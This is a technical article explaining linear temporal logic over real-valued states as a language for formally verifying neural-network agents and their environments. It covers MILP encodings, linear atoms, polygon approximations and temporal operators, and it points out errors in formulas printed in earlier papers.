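# Linear temporal logic over real-valued states as a specification language for neural agents

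## Neural agents, environments and linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic over the reals, written LTL_ℝ, is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time when its state is a list of real numbers. Researchers use it to verify neural agents, which are programs in which a trained neural network repeatedly chooses actions in an environment that changes in response. An engineer writes a requirement as a formula, for instance that a cart never leaves its track, and a verification program tries to prove that every possible run meets the requirement or to find a run that breaks it. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) introduced the name and the full definition, adding statements about real numbers to a logic that computer scientists had long used for ordinary programs.

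Most tools for verifying neural networks check only whether any input in a given range can make the network produce a forbidden output. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and judge it the most mature part of the field; their table of tools lists only three entries that deal with more than one step. An agent can pass such a check at every step and still crash, because each action changes the network's next input and small errors accumulate. Stating and checking a requirement on whole runs therefore requires a model of the network and its environment together, and a language that can describe behaviour over time.

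### Policies with and without memory

The network that picks the actions is the agent's policy. Training, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), sets the network's weights. Verification starts after training, with the weights held constant.

A feed-forward network passes a vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. In the work on LTL_ℝ, that function is nearly always the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The same input always gives the same output, so a feed-forward agent has no memory.

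A recurrent network carries a second vector from step to step, the hidden state h. In the form that Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, use, a recurrent layer computes its new hidden state as

h′ = ReLU(W_x·o + W_h·h + b),

where o is the current input, h the old hidden state, W_x and W_h two weight matrices and b a constant vector. The action then depends on everything the agent has received so far, squeezed into h.

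Memory matters when the agent sees only part of its situation. Suppose an agent must stop a cart before the end of a track but receives only the cart's position. Halfway along, the right action depends on the cart's direction and speed. A feed-forward agent must take the same action every time the cart is at that point, while a recurrent agent can compare the current position with the previous one.

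### The closed loop

The environment's state x is a vector of real numbers that contains everything relevant to what happens next. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) uses as one of its examples a cart whose state is a pair (p, u), where p is its position, between 0 and 10, and u is its velocity. The agent applies a force a between −1 and 1 newton to the one-kilogram cart for one second. The next state is (p + u + a/2, u + a), except that the cart stops if it hits either end. If the cart starts at rest at position 0 and the agent always applies a force of 1 newton, the next three states are (0.5, 1), (2, 2) and (4.5, 3).

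Two more functions complete the model. The observation function o maps the state to what the agent receives, which may be the whole state or only the position. The transition relation τ maps a state and an action to a *set* of possible next states. If the set always has exactly one member, as with the cart, the environment is deterministic. A larger set represents what the engineer cannot predict, such as a gust of wind or a wheel that slips. The members have no probabilities attached, and a proof has to cover all of them.

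With r for the policy, one turn of the loop at step t consists of

- an observation, o_t = o(x_t);
- an action and an updated memory, (a_t, h_{t+1}) = r(o_t, h_t);
- a new state, x_{t+1} ∈ τ(x_t, a_t).

The turn then repeats from x_{t+1}, forming a closed loop. With several agents, each has its own observation function, memory and policy, and τ takes all their actions at once. Control engineers use different terms for the same setup. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) calls the environment a plant P and the policy a neural-network controller N.

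A much smaller system than the cart is enough to show how the logic works. Its state is one number x, and the starting value x₀ lies anywhere in [−1, 1]. The agent sees x exactly and has no memory. Its policy is

a = ReLU(−x/2) − ReLU(x/2),

a feed-forward network with two ReLU units. For x = 0.8 the first unit gives 0 and the second 0.4, so a = −0.4; for x = −0.8 the units swap roles and a = 0.4. In both cases a = −x/2, and the agent pushes the state halfway back to zero. The environment adds a disturbance w, any number in [−0.1, 0.1], fresh at every step. The next state is therefore x + a + w, which comes to x/2 + w.

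### Pnueli's logic and the trouble with propositions

Pnueli (1977) introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) to computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Until then, computer scientists had mostly defined a correct program as one that finishes with the right output for its input. That definition doesn't suit an operating system, which should keep responding to its users rather than finish. Pnueli proposed stating such requirements with two operators from philosophical logic, G ("henceforth always") and F ("it will be"). If p means that a program has requested a resource and q means that the system grants it, then G(p → F q) requires that a grant eventually follows every request.

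LTL now has the temporal operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", along with the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". The temporal operators all act on propositions such as p and q, which are true or false at each moment. The logic is called linear because a formula concerns one sequence of events at a time, with no branching into alternative futures.

Pnueli defined a system as a set of states, possibly infinite, with an initial state and a relation between each state and its possible successors. Pnueli expressly included programs that drive robots and required only that time advance in separate steps, so the closed loop fits the definition. The automatic check at the end of Pnueli's paper does not carry over, because it works for systems with finitely many states, where a finite table can list which propositions are true in each state. To check that p always leads to q, one deletes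 every state where q holds and searches the remaining graph for an endless run from any state where p holds (Pnueli counted only runs in which no process waits for ever). The search ends because the graph is finite, and the requirement fails if such a run exists.

The interval [−1, 1] contains infinitely many states, so a table cannot list them all. One workaround is to divide the state space into cells and label each cell with propositions. However, at 20 cells per dimension, a state of six numbers needs 64 million cells, and a cell that straddles a safety limit contains both safe and unsafe states. Labelling states with propositions is still common in reinforcement learning. Marzari and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which translates the formula into an automaton and combines it with the labelled system. They warn that the result can be exponentially larger than the original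 system.

LTL_ℝ uses linear inequalities over the state instead of labels. For example, a formula contains the inequality x ≤ 0.6 rather than a proposition p that means "the state is at most 0.6". These inequalities are the atoms of the logic and have the general form c·x ≤ d, where c is a constant vector and d is a constant number. The states where an atom is true don't need to be listed, and a solver can reason with the inequality over a whole region at once.

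### When a system satisfies a formula

A path is one infinite run of the closed loop. It starts at an allowed initial state x₀ and continues through x₁, x₂ and so on, each a possible successor of the one before. If the agent has memory, its hidden state evolves alongside. In the small example, starting at 1 with a disturbance of 0.1 at every step gives the path 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, …, which converges to 0.2. With no disturbance, the same start gives 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, …. Different starts and sequences of disturbances produce infinitely many paths, and each formula is either true or false on each path.

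A system S satisfies a formula φ, written S ⊨ φ, if φ is true on *every* path from *every* allowed initial state. A single path on which φ is false refutes the claim, and engineers can use that path to see exactly which initial state and disturbances lead to the failure. Simulation can find such a path, but it cannot establish that S ⊨ φ, because any finite number of simulations leaves infinitely many paths untested.

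Because a system satisfies a formula only if every path does, it can fail to satisfy both a formula and its negation. Take the statement "after one step the state is at most 0". It is false on the paths that start at 1, since x₁ is then at least 0.4, and true on those that start at −1. The system therefore satisfies neither the statement nor its negation, although it trivially satisfies the two joined by "or". If a verifier reports that S ⊨ φ fails, one may conclude only that some path violates φ.

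Three demands on the small system will serve as test cases:

- **Next step:** after one step, the state lies between −0.6 and 0.6.
- **Until:** within three steps the state comes to lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and until it does, it stays between −1 and 1.
- **Always:** the state stays between −1 and 1 for ever.

A reader can check the next-step requirement by hand. Since x₁ = x₀/2 + w, where x₀/2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and w between −0.1 and 0.1, x₁ lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and the requirement holds on all paths. The until requirement calls for the same reasoning over three steps. The path 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 reaches the target only at the third step, the last one allowed, and lands exactly on its boundary. The always requirement covers infinitely many steps, so it needs a different kind of argument.

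### Why everything is piecewise linear

The small system is easy because every formula in it is linear. Real policies are not, but policies with ReLU units are piecewise linear, which verifiers can use. A function is piecewise linear if its domain splits into finitely many regions and the function is linear, up to an added constant, on each. ReLU has two pieces, one for negative inputs and one for the rest. Sums and compositions of piecewise linear functions are also piecewise linear, so a whole ReLU network is too, although the number of pieces can double with each added unit. If the environment is also piecewise linear, as the cart is, the closed loop remains piecewise linear over any fixed number of steps. An environment with curved dynamics, such as a pendulum with its sine term, first needs a piecewise linear approximation.

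This structure allows verification by mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). A MILP problem consists of linear equations and inequalities over real and integer variables, and a solver either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. For each ReLU unit, a binary variable indicates which of the two linear pieces applies. The verifier then uses the solver to search for a path that violates the formula. If there is no such path, the formula holds.

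### From reachability to full temporal logic

The line of work that led to LTL_ℝ began with a simpler problem, reachability. In 2018 Akintunde and colleagues asked whether a closed loop can reach a given set of states, typically bad ones, after one step, a fixed number of steps or any number of steps. In the last case, their procedure gives a full answer only if the set of states reached so far eventually stops growing, which it may never do. They also asked whether the agent can come to perform a given action. Their agents were feed-forward and saw the full state, and their environments were deterministic. They applied the method to a trained pendulum controller and found a state in which the pendulum was leaning and moving to the left and the controller let it speed up further in that direction. The solver showed that this could not happen in the mirror-image case on the right. Nothing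 in the task called for this asymmetry, and they suspected a bias in the training data.

A year later, *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) added recurrent agents, partial observation and temporal formulas. A formula could require that a condition hold after k steps, or that one condition hold until another does, within k steps. The two forms could not be nested inside each other. To check these formulas, the paper unrolled the recurrent network into a feed-forward one with a fresh copy of its layers for every step, so the network became very large as k grew. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) allowed the environment to have several possible next states, but returned to feed-forward agents and used a branching-time logic instead of LTL.

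In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio combined recurrent agents with non-deterministic environments and replaced the unrolling with a more compact encoding. They also added "always", the first requirement without a time limit in this line of work for agents with memory. It applied only to a single condition on the state and could not yet be combined with the other operators. Two years later, Hosseini and colleagues removed that restriction with LTL_ℝ, which lets the operators nest freely and covers several agents acting at once. A formula can now require, for example, that an agent reach its target and stay there. They also proved that no algorithm can decide every formula that has no time limit, so their methods sometimes end without an answer for such formulas.

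Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, question whether exact proof is the right aim for agents with memory. They argue that verifiers must either track which hidden states can really occur, which is intractable, or enclose them in a region that also contains states no agent could reach. They propose to sample hidden states by running the policy and to estimate, for a given observation, what share of the feasible ones leads to an unwanted action. Their objection to oversized regions is serious, since these do cause false alarms. Their hardness result is less damaging than it looks, because it concerns measuring the exact size of the bad region, while a proof of safety only has to show that the region is empty. Their estimate also differs from checking an LTL_ℝ formula, because it concerns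 one decision at one observation and has a margin of error. But Marzari and Marchesini are right that the exact methods for closed loops need an explicit model of the environment, and nobody has written one for many of the tasks on which people train recurrent agents.

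## What linear inequalities can say about a state

An atom c·x ≤ d is true on a half-space, which consists of a flat boundary and everything on one side of it. For the cart with state (p, u), setting c = (1, 1) and d = 10 gives the atom p + u ≤ 10, which is true if the cart, coasting for one second, would not overshoot the end of its track. Its boundary is the line p + u = 10 in the plane of positions and velocities. In three dimensions the boundary is a plane, and in higher dimensions it is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The vector c is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the side where the atom is false. Changing d shifts the boundary without rotating it.

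### Boxes, polytopes and their unions

Joining atoms with "and" intersects their half-spaces. For example, 2 ≤ p ≤ 8 and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 combines four atoms (p ≥ 2 is written as −p ≤ −2) and describes a box. If the boundaries can also be slanted, "and" can describe any polytope, a bounded region with finitely many flat faces. Polytopes are convex, which means that the straight line between any two points in a polytope stays inside it.

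"Or" combines regions, whether or not they touch, so it can describe two separate parking bays or an L-shaped corridor. "Not" turns a region into its complement. For example, a robot is outside a rectangular obstacle if it is to the left, to the right, in front or behind, which takes four inequalities joined by "or". Hosseini and Lomuscio use the standard term "semi-linear sets" for all the regions that can be built from finitely many half-spaces in this way.

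Leaving out one linear inequality can greatly change a requirement. In their experiment with a pole balanced on a cart, Hosseini and colleagues require that the pole's angle θ always satisfy θ ≤ ε and the cart's position x always satisfy |x| ≤ 1. The formula as printed has no lower bound on θ, so the pole can fall to the other side without violating it. This is probably a mistake, since their formula for a lunar lander bounds |θ|.

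### What fits exactly and what does not

The condition |x| ≤ 1 is exactly x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ 1. Its opposite number, |x| ≥ 1, needs "or". Two common distances also fit exactly. The L∞ distance between two points is the largest difference in any coordinate, and in n dimensions a bound on it takes 2n atoms. The L1 distance is the sum of the differences, and a bound on it takes one atom for every combination of signs, 2ⁿ in all. In the plane that is only four. Hosseini and colleagues use this distance in a task where agents have to cover landmarks, and count an agent as having arrived if it is within an L1 distance of 0.1 of one. For a landmark at (1/2, 0) and an agent at (a, b), the atoms are

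±(a − 1/2) ± b ≤ 0.1,

with all four choices of signs. With four landmarks, "the agent is at some landmark" takes sixteen atoms.

Many policies compute a score for each action and take the highest-scoring one. If the scores are y₀, y₁ and y₂, then "action 1 scores highest" is written as y₁ ≥ y₀ and y₁ ≥ y₂. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot facing an obstacle, where action 0 means "forward" and the safe condition is max(y₁, y₂) > y₀. This condition is equivalent to y₁ > y₀ or y₂ > y₀, which replaces the maximum with two linear inequalities.

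Some conditions can be written as linear inequalities even though their usual formulas are nonlinear. For example, the limit u² ≤ 4 on the cart's speed is equivalent to −2 ≤ u ≤ 2. Similarly, if a car at distance p from a wall approaches it at speed u > 0, the car is at least two seconds from impact when p/u ≥ 2, which is equivalent to p − 2u ≥ 0.

Linear inequalities cannot express a bound on Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The points within distance r of the origin satisfy x² + y² ≤ r², and their boundary is a circle. A finite combination of half-spaces has a boundary made of finitely many flat pieces, but no part of a circle is flat. Bounds on the product of two variables are ruled out for the same reason, since the boundary of xy ≤ 1 is a hyperbola. The cart's stopping condition is a practical example. Braking at 1 newton, the cart needs a distance of about u²/2 to stop, so it can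 stop before the end if p + u²/2 ≤ 10, and the boundary of this condition is a parabola.

This restriction comes from the solvers, since such conditions are not hard to write down. VNN-LIB is the common query format for tools that check a network's inputs and outputs, and the grammar defined in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) permits products of variables. A tool that relies on MILP must still reject or approximate queries that contain them.

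### Replacing a disc with a polygon

Suppose a robot must stay within r = 10 metres of its base. An engineer can replace the disc with a regular polygon of n sides whose corners lie on the circle. The polygon is the "and" of n atoms, for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1:

x·cos(2πk/n) + y·sin(2πk/n) ≤ r·cos(π/n).

The right-hand side is the distance from the centre to the middle of each side. With 8 sides, this distance is 9.24 metres, so the robot loses up to 7.6% of its permitted range. With 16 sides, it is 9.81 metres, and the loss is up to 1.9%. Doubling the number of sides cuts the loss to about a quarter, and 71 sides bring it below 0.1%.

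This inscribed polygon lies inside the disc, so a proof that the robot stays in the polygon also proves that it stays in the disc. An obstacle requires the circumscribed polygon, whose sides touch the circle from outside. With an inscribed polygon, the robot could enter the gap between a side and the arc and hit a round pillar while satisfying the formula. The inequalities for the circumscribed polygon have r on the right-hand side instead of r·cos(π/n), and its corners are r/cos(π/n) from the center, which is 8.2% beyond the circle for 8 sides and 2.0% for 16.

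In both cases the approximate requirement has to be stricter than the real one. The same principle applies to conditional requirements. If a robot must slow down within 5 metres of a person, the circumscribed polygon is the safe choice, because the requirement to slow down then starts slightly early and never late. Stricter requirements can cause false alarms. When a verifier reports a run that leaves the inscribed octagon, the engineer should compute the true distance at that state. If it is still below 10 metres, the run breaks only the approximation, and a polygon with more sides may avoid the false alarm.

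The number of flat faces needed to approximate a ball grows quickly with dimension. The gap between a face and the ball grows with the square of the distance from the point where they touch. If the gap must stay within a small fraction ε of the radius, each face can cover a patch about √ε times the radius wide. The surface of a ball in n dimensions has n − 1 dimensions, so covering it takes on the order of (1/ε)^((n−1)/2) faces. Halving the error requires about 1.4 times as many faces in the plane, twice as many in three dimensions and 45 times as many in twelve.

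Even a coarse approximation of a ball by a polytope needs many faces in high dimensions. Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, proves that a polytope which contains a ball and fits into a concentric ball d times as large has at least e^(n/(2d²)) faces. For d = 1.1 and n = 100, that is about 9 × 10¹⁷. A cube in 100 dimensions has only 200 faces, but its corners are ten times as far from the centre as the middles of its faces. This growth matters little for obstacles and safety zones, which have two or three dimensions. It becomes a problem if a requirement bounds the Euclidean size of a whole state vector.

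Extra variables can avoid much of this growth. The L1 condition |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ r takes 2ⁿ atoms, about a million for n = 20. With additional variables s₁, …, sₙ, it can be written as −sᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ sᵢ for every i and s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ r, which is 41 inequalities for the same n. *On Polyhedral Approximations of the Second-Order Cone* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2001) gives a similar construction for Euclidean distance, in which the number of inequalities grows only in proportion to the dimension times ln(1/ε).

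LTL_ℝ atoms cannot contain such variables, but a verifier can add them to its MILP problem. This is enough when the verifier searches for a state inside the region, as it does for an obstacle. When it searches for a state outside, the solver could set sᵢ larger than |xᵢ| and report a violation where none exists. To prevent this, each sᵢ must equal |xᵢ| exactly, which requires a binary variable. Alternatively, because the L1 distance is a piecewise linear function of the state's coordinates, the engineer can add it to the state as an extra coordinate and bound it with a single atom.

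### Strict inequalities

The negation of c·x ≤ d is c·x > d, a strict inequality that excludes the boundary. Such negations come up in nearly every verification task because the verifier searches for a state that violates the formula. Akintunde and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues both used Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver that does not accept strict inequalities. One reason is that a problem with a strict inequality may have no best solution. For example, there is no smallest number x > 0. The other reason is that Gurobi treats a constraint as satisfied if it holds within a small tolerance, by default 10⁻⁶, so it cannot distinguish x < a from x ≤ a.

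One remedy is to leave the atom out of the constraints and maximise c·x over all states the system can reach at that step. If the maximum is at most d, the atom holds in all of them. Hosseini and colleagues use this method. In the small system of the previous section, where the next state is x/2 + w, the largest possible x₁ is 0.6, so the atom x₁ ≤ 0.6 holds, but it would fail with any smaller bound.

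If the solver has to violate several atoms at once, it can maximise a margin s subject to c₁·x ≥ d₁ + s, c₂·x ≥ d₂ + s and so on, since there is no single quantity c·x to maximise. If the largest margin is positive, one state violates all the atoms.

The other remedy adds a tolerance and searches for c·x ≥ d + ε. Gurobi recommends this method and gives 10⁻³ as an example, but leaves the size of ε to the user, since only the user knows which differences matter. ε must exceed the solver's own tolerance to have any effect. If the search finds nothing, this shows only that c·x < d + ε, and a violation smaller than ε may remain. For a safety limit it is better to search for c·x ≥ d, which counts the boundary as a violation. An empty result then proves the atom, although the small system would fail this test for x₁ ≤ 0.6 because x₁ can equal 0.6.

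Another family of solvers, for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), combines logical search with arithmetic and can accept strict inequalities. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that their usual method for linear arithmetic extends easily to strict inequalities, but that verifying networks seldom requires them. I would not change solvers to get them, because in physical tasks a requirement that depends on the difference between < and ≤ usually has a badly chosen limit.

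### Three versions of the atom

The papers that led to LTL_ℝ define their atoms differently.

| Paper | Atom | Connectives between atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues, 2019 | compares two entries of the state, or one entry with a constant | "or" |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023 | c·x < d | "and", "or", "not" |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2025 | c·x ≤ d | "and", "or", "not" |

The 2019 grammar has no sums, so it allows p ≤ 9 and p ≤ u but not p + u ≤ 10. It also leaves out "and", because the verifier searches for violations by negating the formula and adding the result to the problem as linear constraints that must all hold. Negating "p ≤ 2 or u ≤ 1" gives two such constraints, "p > 2 and u > 1", but negating "p ≤ 2 and u ≤ 1" gives "p > 2 or u > 1", where only one of the two has to hold.

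Two separate checks can replace the missing "and" when a requirement is about one fixed step, but not when an agent has to reach a target at some unspecified step, because it might meet one half of the condition at one step and the other half at another. The restriction was for convenience, since a MILP can encode "or" with binary variables, and the 2023 grammar removed the restriction.

The change from < to ≤ between 2023 and 2025 doesn't affect what the language can express, because "not" turns each form into the other, but it does affect the solver. A violation of c·x < d is c·x ≥ d, which Gurobi accepts directly, while a violation of c·x ≤ d is c·x > d, a strict inequality that Gurobi doesn't accept directly.

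### State, observation or memory

In all three papers, the atoms refer to the environment's state, including parts the agent never observes. For example, a formula can bound the cart's velocity even if the agent observes only its position.

The distinction between observation and state matters when the sensor doesn't capture the full state. Suppose the cart's track has length 10 but its position sensor reads only up to 9, so the agent receives o = min(p, 9). The formula "the observed position is always at most 9" then holds on every path, whatever the agent does, but "p is always at most 9" can fail. Under the constant push of 1 newton from the previous section, the cart is at 8 after four steps and hits the end of the track at the fifth, where the agent receives 9.

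Atoms over the state can also express any linear condition on the observation. The observation o is a piecewise linear function of the state x, so an inequality on o translates into a combination of inequalities on x. This requires any sensor noise to be one of the state's coordinates. Conditions on observations are still useful for describing how an agent should respond to its inputs, for instance by braking whenever the measured distance falls below two metres. They are also the only conditions that a monitor with the same sensors can check while the agent is running.

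Hosseini and colleagues leave the agent's hidden state out of the atoms because they don't want to reason about it, and they say that adding it would be trivial. Extending the grammar would be, but the new atoms would be hard to use because no one assigns a meaning to the third entry of a recurrent network's memory, and retraining can change what it encodes. A requirement that the memory stay within numerical bounds still makes sense. In VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues allow conditions on a network's internal values, such as the encodings that one part of a network passes to another. Action scores are also outside the environment's state, so an LTL_ℝ formula can refer to them only if the engineer copies them into that state.

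### Why a pedestrian has no formula over pixels

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a vector of 150,528 numbers, and an atom over it compares a weighted sum of brightnesses with a constant. No such atom can express "a pedestrian is ahead". An image of a dark figure on a light street and its negative, in which every brightness v becomes 255 − v, both show a pedestrian, but their average is a uniform grey image with no pedestrian in it. Half-spaces are convex, so any atom that is true of both images is also true of the grey one, and joining atoms with "and" does not help. A formula could in principle use "or" to list a separate polytope for every posture, coat, distance and lighting condition, but nobody can write that list.

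Breaking the concept into parts doesn't solve the problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a definition by leg, torso, arm and head relies on four more concepts that nobody can specify. Specifying which inputs are images of a street is just as hard. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), specifications therefore usually cover small regions around the training images. A proof about these regions shows that slightly altered copies of known images don't cause errors, but it doesn't show how the network behaves on images of a new street.

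One workaround is to have a second network recognise the object. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the example is a car that must respond to stop signs. A network g detects the signs, and the requirement becomes a simple constraint on the outputs of g and the driving network. The paper recommends training g on different data so that the two networks do not share systematic errors. Even so, if g misses a sign, the car satisfies the formula whatever it does.

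*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) applies the inequality to a network's internal representation of the image, a vector z, instead of to the pixels. Vectors a and b for two concepts, such as "wheels" and "ears", come from a model trained on captioned images. The image counts as showing more of the first concept if z makes a smaller angle with a than with b. This is a linear condition, z·(a/|a| − b/|b|) > 0, so a half-space separates the concepts in that representation. Its meaning depends on how well the vectors match the human concepts, and Mangal and colleagues warn that a network may entangle concepts so that no suitable directions exist.

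For a closed loop, the most natural solution is to state the requirement over the environment's state. If the state contains the positions of the car and the pedestrian, "a pedestrian is less than 20 metres ahead and within 2 metres of the car's path" needs only a few atoms. *CAMUS* (2019) proposes this for perception systems in general, with the parameters of a simulator as the state. The difficult part is then the observation function, which turns the state into an image and must be in a form that the verifier can analyse. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a neural network, the decoder, to produce the images and verifies it together with the perception network, so the proof covers pedestrians only as the decoder draws them.

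## Next step, bounded until and always: syntax and meaning

An atom describes one state. LTL_ℝ describes a run by adding temporal operators, which specify when a condition must hold. The papers that led to LTL_ℝ differ in the temporal formulas they allow. In the table, C, C₁ and C₂ are conditions on a single state, k is a fixed number of steps, and φ and ψ are formulas of any kind.

| Paper | Formulas | Nesting of temporal operators |
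|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues, 2019 | ○^k C, C₁ U^{≤k} C₂ | no |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023 | ○^k C, C₁ U^{≤k} C₂, □C | no |
| Hosseini and colleagues, 2025 | c·x ≤ d, ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ, ○φ, ψ U φ, ψ R φ, □φ, ◇φ | yes |

¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". ○ is "next" (X in the 2019 paper), U is "until", R is "release", □ is "always" and ◇ is "eventually". Repeating "next" k times gives ○^k, which means "after k steps". The 2025 grammar allows nesting, so □◇C and □(C₁ → ○C₂) are also formulas. The arrow means "if … then", and C₁ → ○C₂ abbreviates ¬C₁ ∨ ○C₂.

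### Evaluating a formula on a path

A formula is true or false at every step t of a path, and the path satisfies the formula if it is true at step 0. "Not", "and" and "or" work as usual at each step. The other rules are:

- c·x ≤ d is true at step t if c·x_t ≤ d.
- ○φ is true at step t if φ is true at step t + 1.
- □φ is true at step t if φ is true at t and at every later step.
- ◇φ is true at step t if φ is true at t or at some later step.
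- ψ U φ is true at step t if there is an i ≥ 0 such that φ is true at step t + i and ψ is true at every step from t to t + i − 1.
- ψ U^{≤k} φ is the same with the extra condition i ≤ k.

When the disturbance is 0.1 at every step, the small system from the first section can follow the path 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, …, given by x_t = 0.2 + 0.8/2^t. On this path ○(|x| ≤ 0.6) is true, since x₁ = 0.6, and □(|x| ≤ 1) is true, since the values fall from 1 toward 0.2. ◇(x ≤ 0.2) is false because the values converge to 0.2 but never reach it.

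The formula (|x| ≤ 1) U^{≤4} (|x| ≤ 0.25) is true because |x| ≤ 0.25 first holds at step 4 and |x| ≤ 1 holds at steps 0 to 3. With a limit of 3 it is false, because the values of |x| at steps 0 to 3 are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, all above 0.25.

Two details of until are easy to get wrong. If φ is true immediately, ψ doesn't matter, so even (x ≤ −5) U (x ≥ 1) is true on this path. Also, φ must become true at some point. The operator without this requirement is "weak until", (ψ U φ) ∨ □ψ, and people often mean this when they write until. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, gives the example "x until y, and eventually y". The formula is correct, but its second half is redundant, which suggests that whoever writes it believes until would allow y never to become true. Participants in the study made far more errors when translating English into LTL than on the other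 types of question.

### Unfolding a bounded until

A bounded until is an abbreviation. Its rule asks for some i from 0 to k such that φ holds at step i and ψ at every earlier step. Because i has only k + 1 possible values, "some i" is a finite "or", and "every earlier step" is a finite "and":

ψ U^{≤k} φ = ⋁_{i=0…k} ( ○^i φ ∧ ⋀_{j=0…i−1} ○^j ψ ).

When i = 0, the inner "and" has no terms, so it counts as true. When k = 2, the right-hand side is φ ∨ (ψ ∧ ○φ) ∨ (ψ ∧ ○ψ ∧ ○²φ).

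Written out like this, the formula contains k(k + 1)/2 copies of ψ, which is 210 for k = 20. A recursive version needs only k copies:

ψ U^{≤k} φ = φ ∨ (ψ ∧ ○(ψ U^{≤k−1} φ)), with ψ U^{≤0} φ = φ.

Bounded until requires that either φ holds now, or ψ holds now and the same requirement holds at the next step with the bound reduced by one.

Hosseini and colleagues swap ψ and φ in the unfolding they give when they introduce the bounded until, so the right-hand side describes φ U^{≤k} ψ. The order is correct in their proof of Theorem 3. In the example with limit 3, the swapped version is true immediately because |x| ≤ 1 holds at step 0. Every path of the small system starts in [−1, 1], so a verifier that used the swapped unfolding would accept any agent.

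Bounded "eventually", ◇^{≤k} φ, is φ ∨ ○φ ∨ … ∨ ○^k φ, and bounded "always", □^{≤k} φ, is the same formula with "and" in place of "or". The proof of Theorem 3 starts both at step 1 instead of step 0, which contradicts the paper's definition of ◇ and □ and would leave an unsafe initial state undetected.

Unfolding every bounded operator leaves only ○, ¬, ∧, ∨ and atoms, so the truth of the formula depends on a fixed number of steps, called its horizon. The bounds of nested operators add up, so ◇^{≤3} □^{≤5} C has horizon 8.

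### Release

When a verifier negates a formula, it moves "not" inwards until it stands only in front of atoms. Most operators have a partner that makes this possible: ¬□φ is ◇¬φ, and ¬○φ is ○¬φ, since a path has exactly one next state. The partner of until is release, with the definition

ψ R φ = ¬(¬ψ U ¬φ).

The part in brackets, ¬ψ U ¬φ, is true if φ fails at some step and ψ has failed at every step before it. Its negation is true if, at every step, either φ holds or ψ has held at an earlier step. So φ must hold up to and including the first step at which ψ holds, and if ψ never holds, φ must hold forever. For the cart with position p and velocity u, (p ≥ 9) R (|u| ≤ 2) means that the cart keeps its speed within 2 up to and including the step at which it reaches position 9, or forever if it never gets there. The until formula (|u| ≤ 2) U (p ≥ 9) requires the cart to reach position 9, but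 allows its speed to exceed 2 at the step when it does.

The bounded release has one case for each way of meeting the requirement:

ψ R^{≤k} φ = ⋀_{j=0…k} ○^j φ ∨ ⋁_{i=0…k−1} ( ○^i ψ ∧ ⋀_{j=0…i} ○^j φ ).

Hosseini and colleagues' printed version swaps ψ and φ again and omits the case where φ holds throughout. With the swap corrected, their shorter formula would still be useful for proving a release without a time limit, because a path on which ψ becomes true within the time limit satisfies the release whatever happens later. The formula could not refute such a release, because φ may hold forever.

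### Common requirements as formulas

Most robot requirements take one of a few forms. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 patterns from them, each with a formula to fill in. They could produce 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications with these patterns. The table shows some common forms, where Bad, Goal, Alarm and Safe stand for conditions on the state, such as lying in a given box.

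| Requirement | Formula | Nesting |
|---|---|---|
| never enter Bad | □¬Bad | no |
| reach Goal within k steps and avoid Bad until then | ¬Bad U^{≤k} Goal | no |
| respond to every Alarm within k steps | □(Alarm → ◇^{≤k} Safe) | yes |
| after an Alarm, avoid Bad until reaching Goal | □(Alarm → (¬Bad U Goal)) | yes |
| reach Goal and remain there | ◇□Goal | yes |
| return to Goal again and again | □◇Goal | yes |

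*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of an until inside an "always": whenever the robot is at street 5, it must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. Their program translates such instructions into LTL and is small enough to run on the robot. In one test, it found a formula equivalent to the intended one for 80% of the instructions. The figure was 66% in another test, where the formulas had structures absent from its training data.

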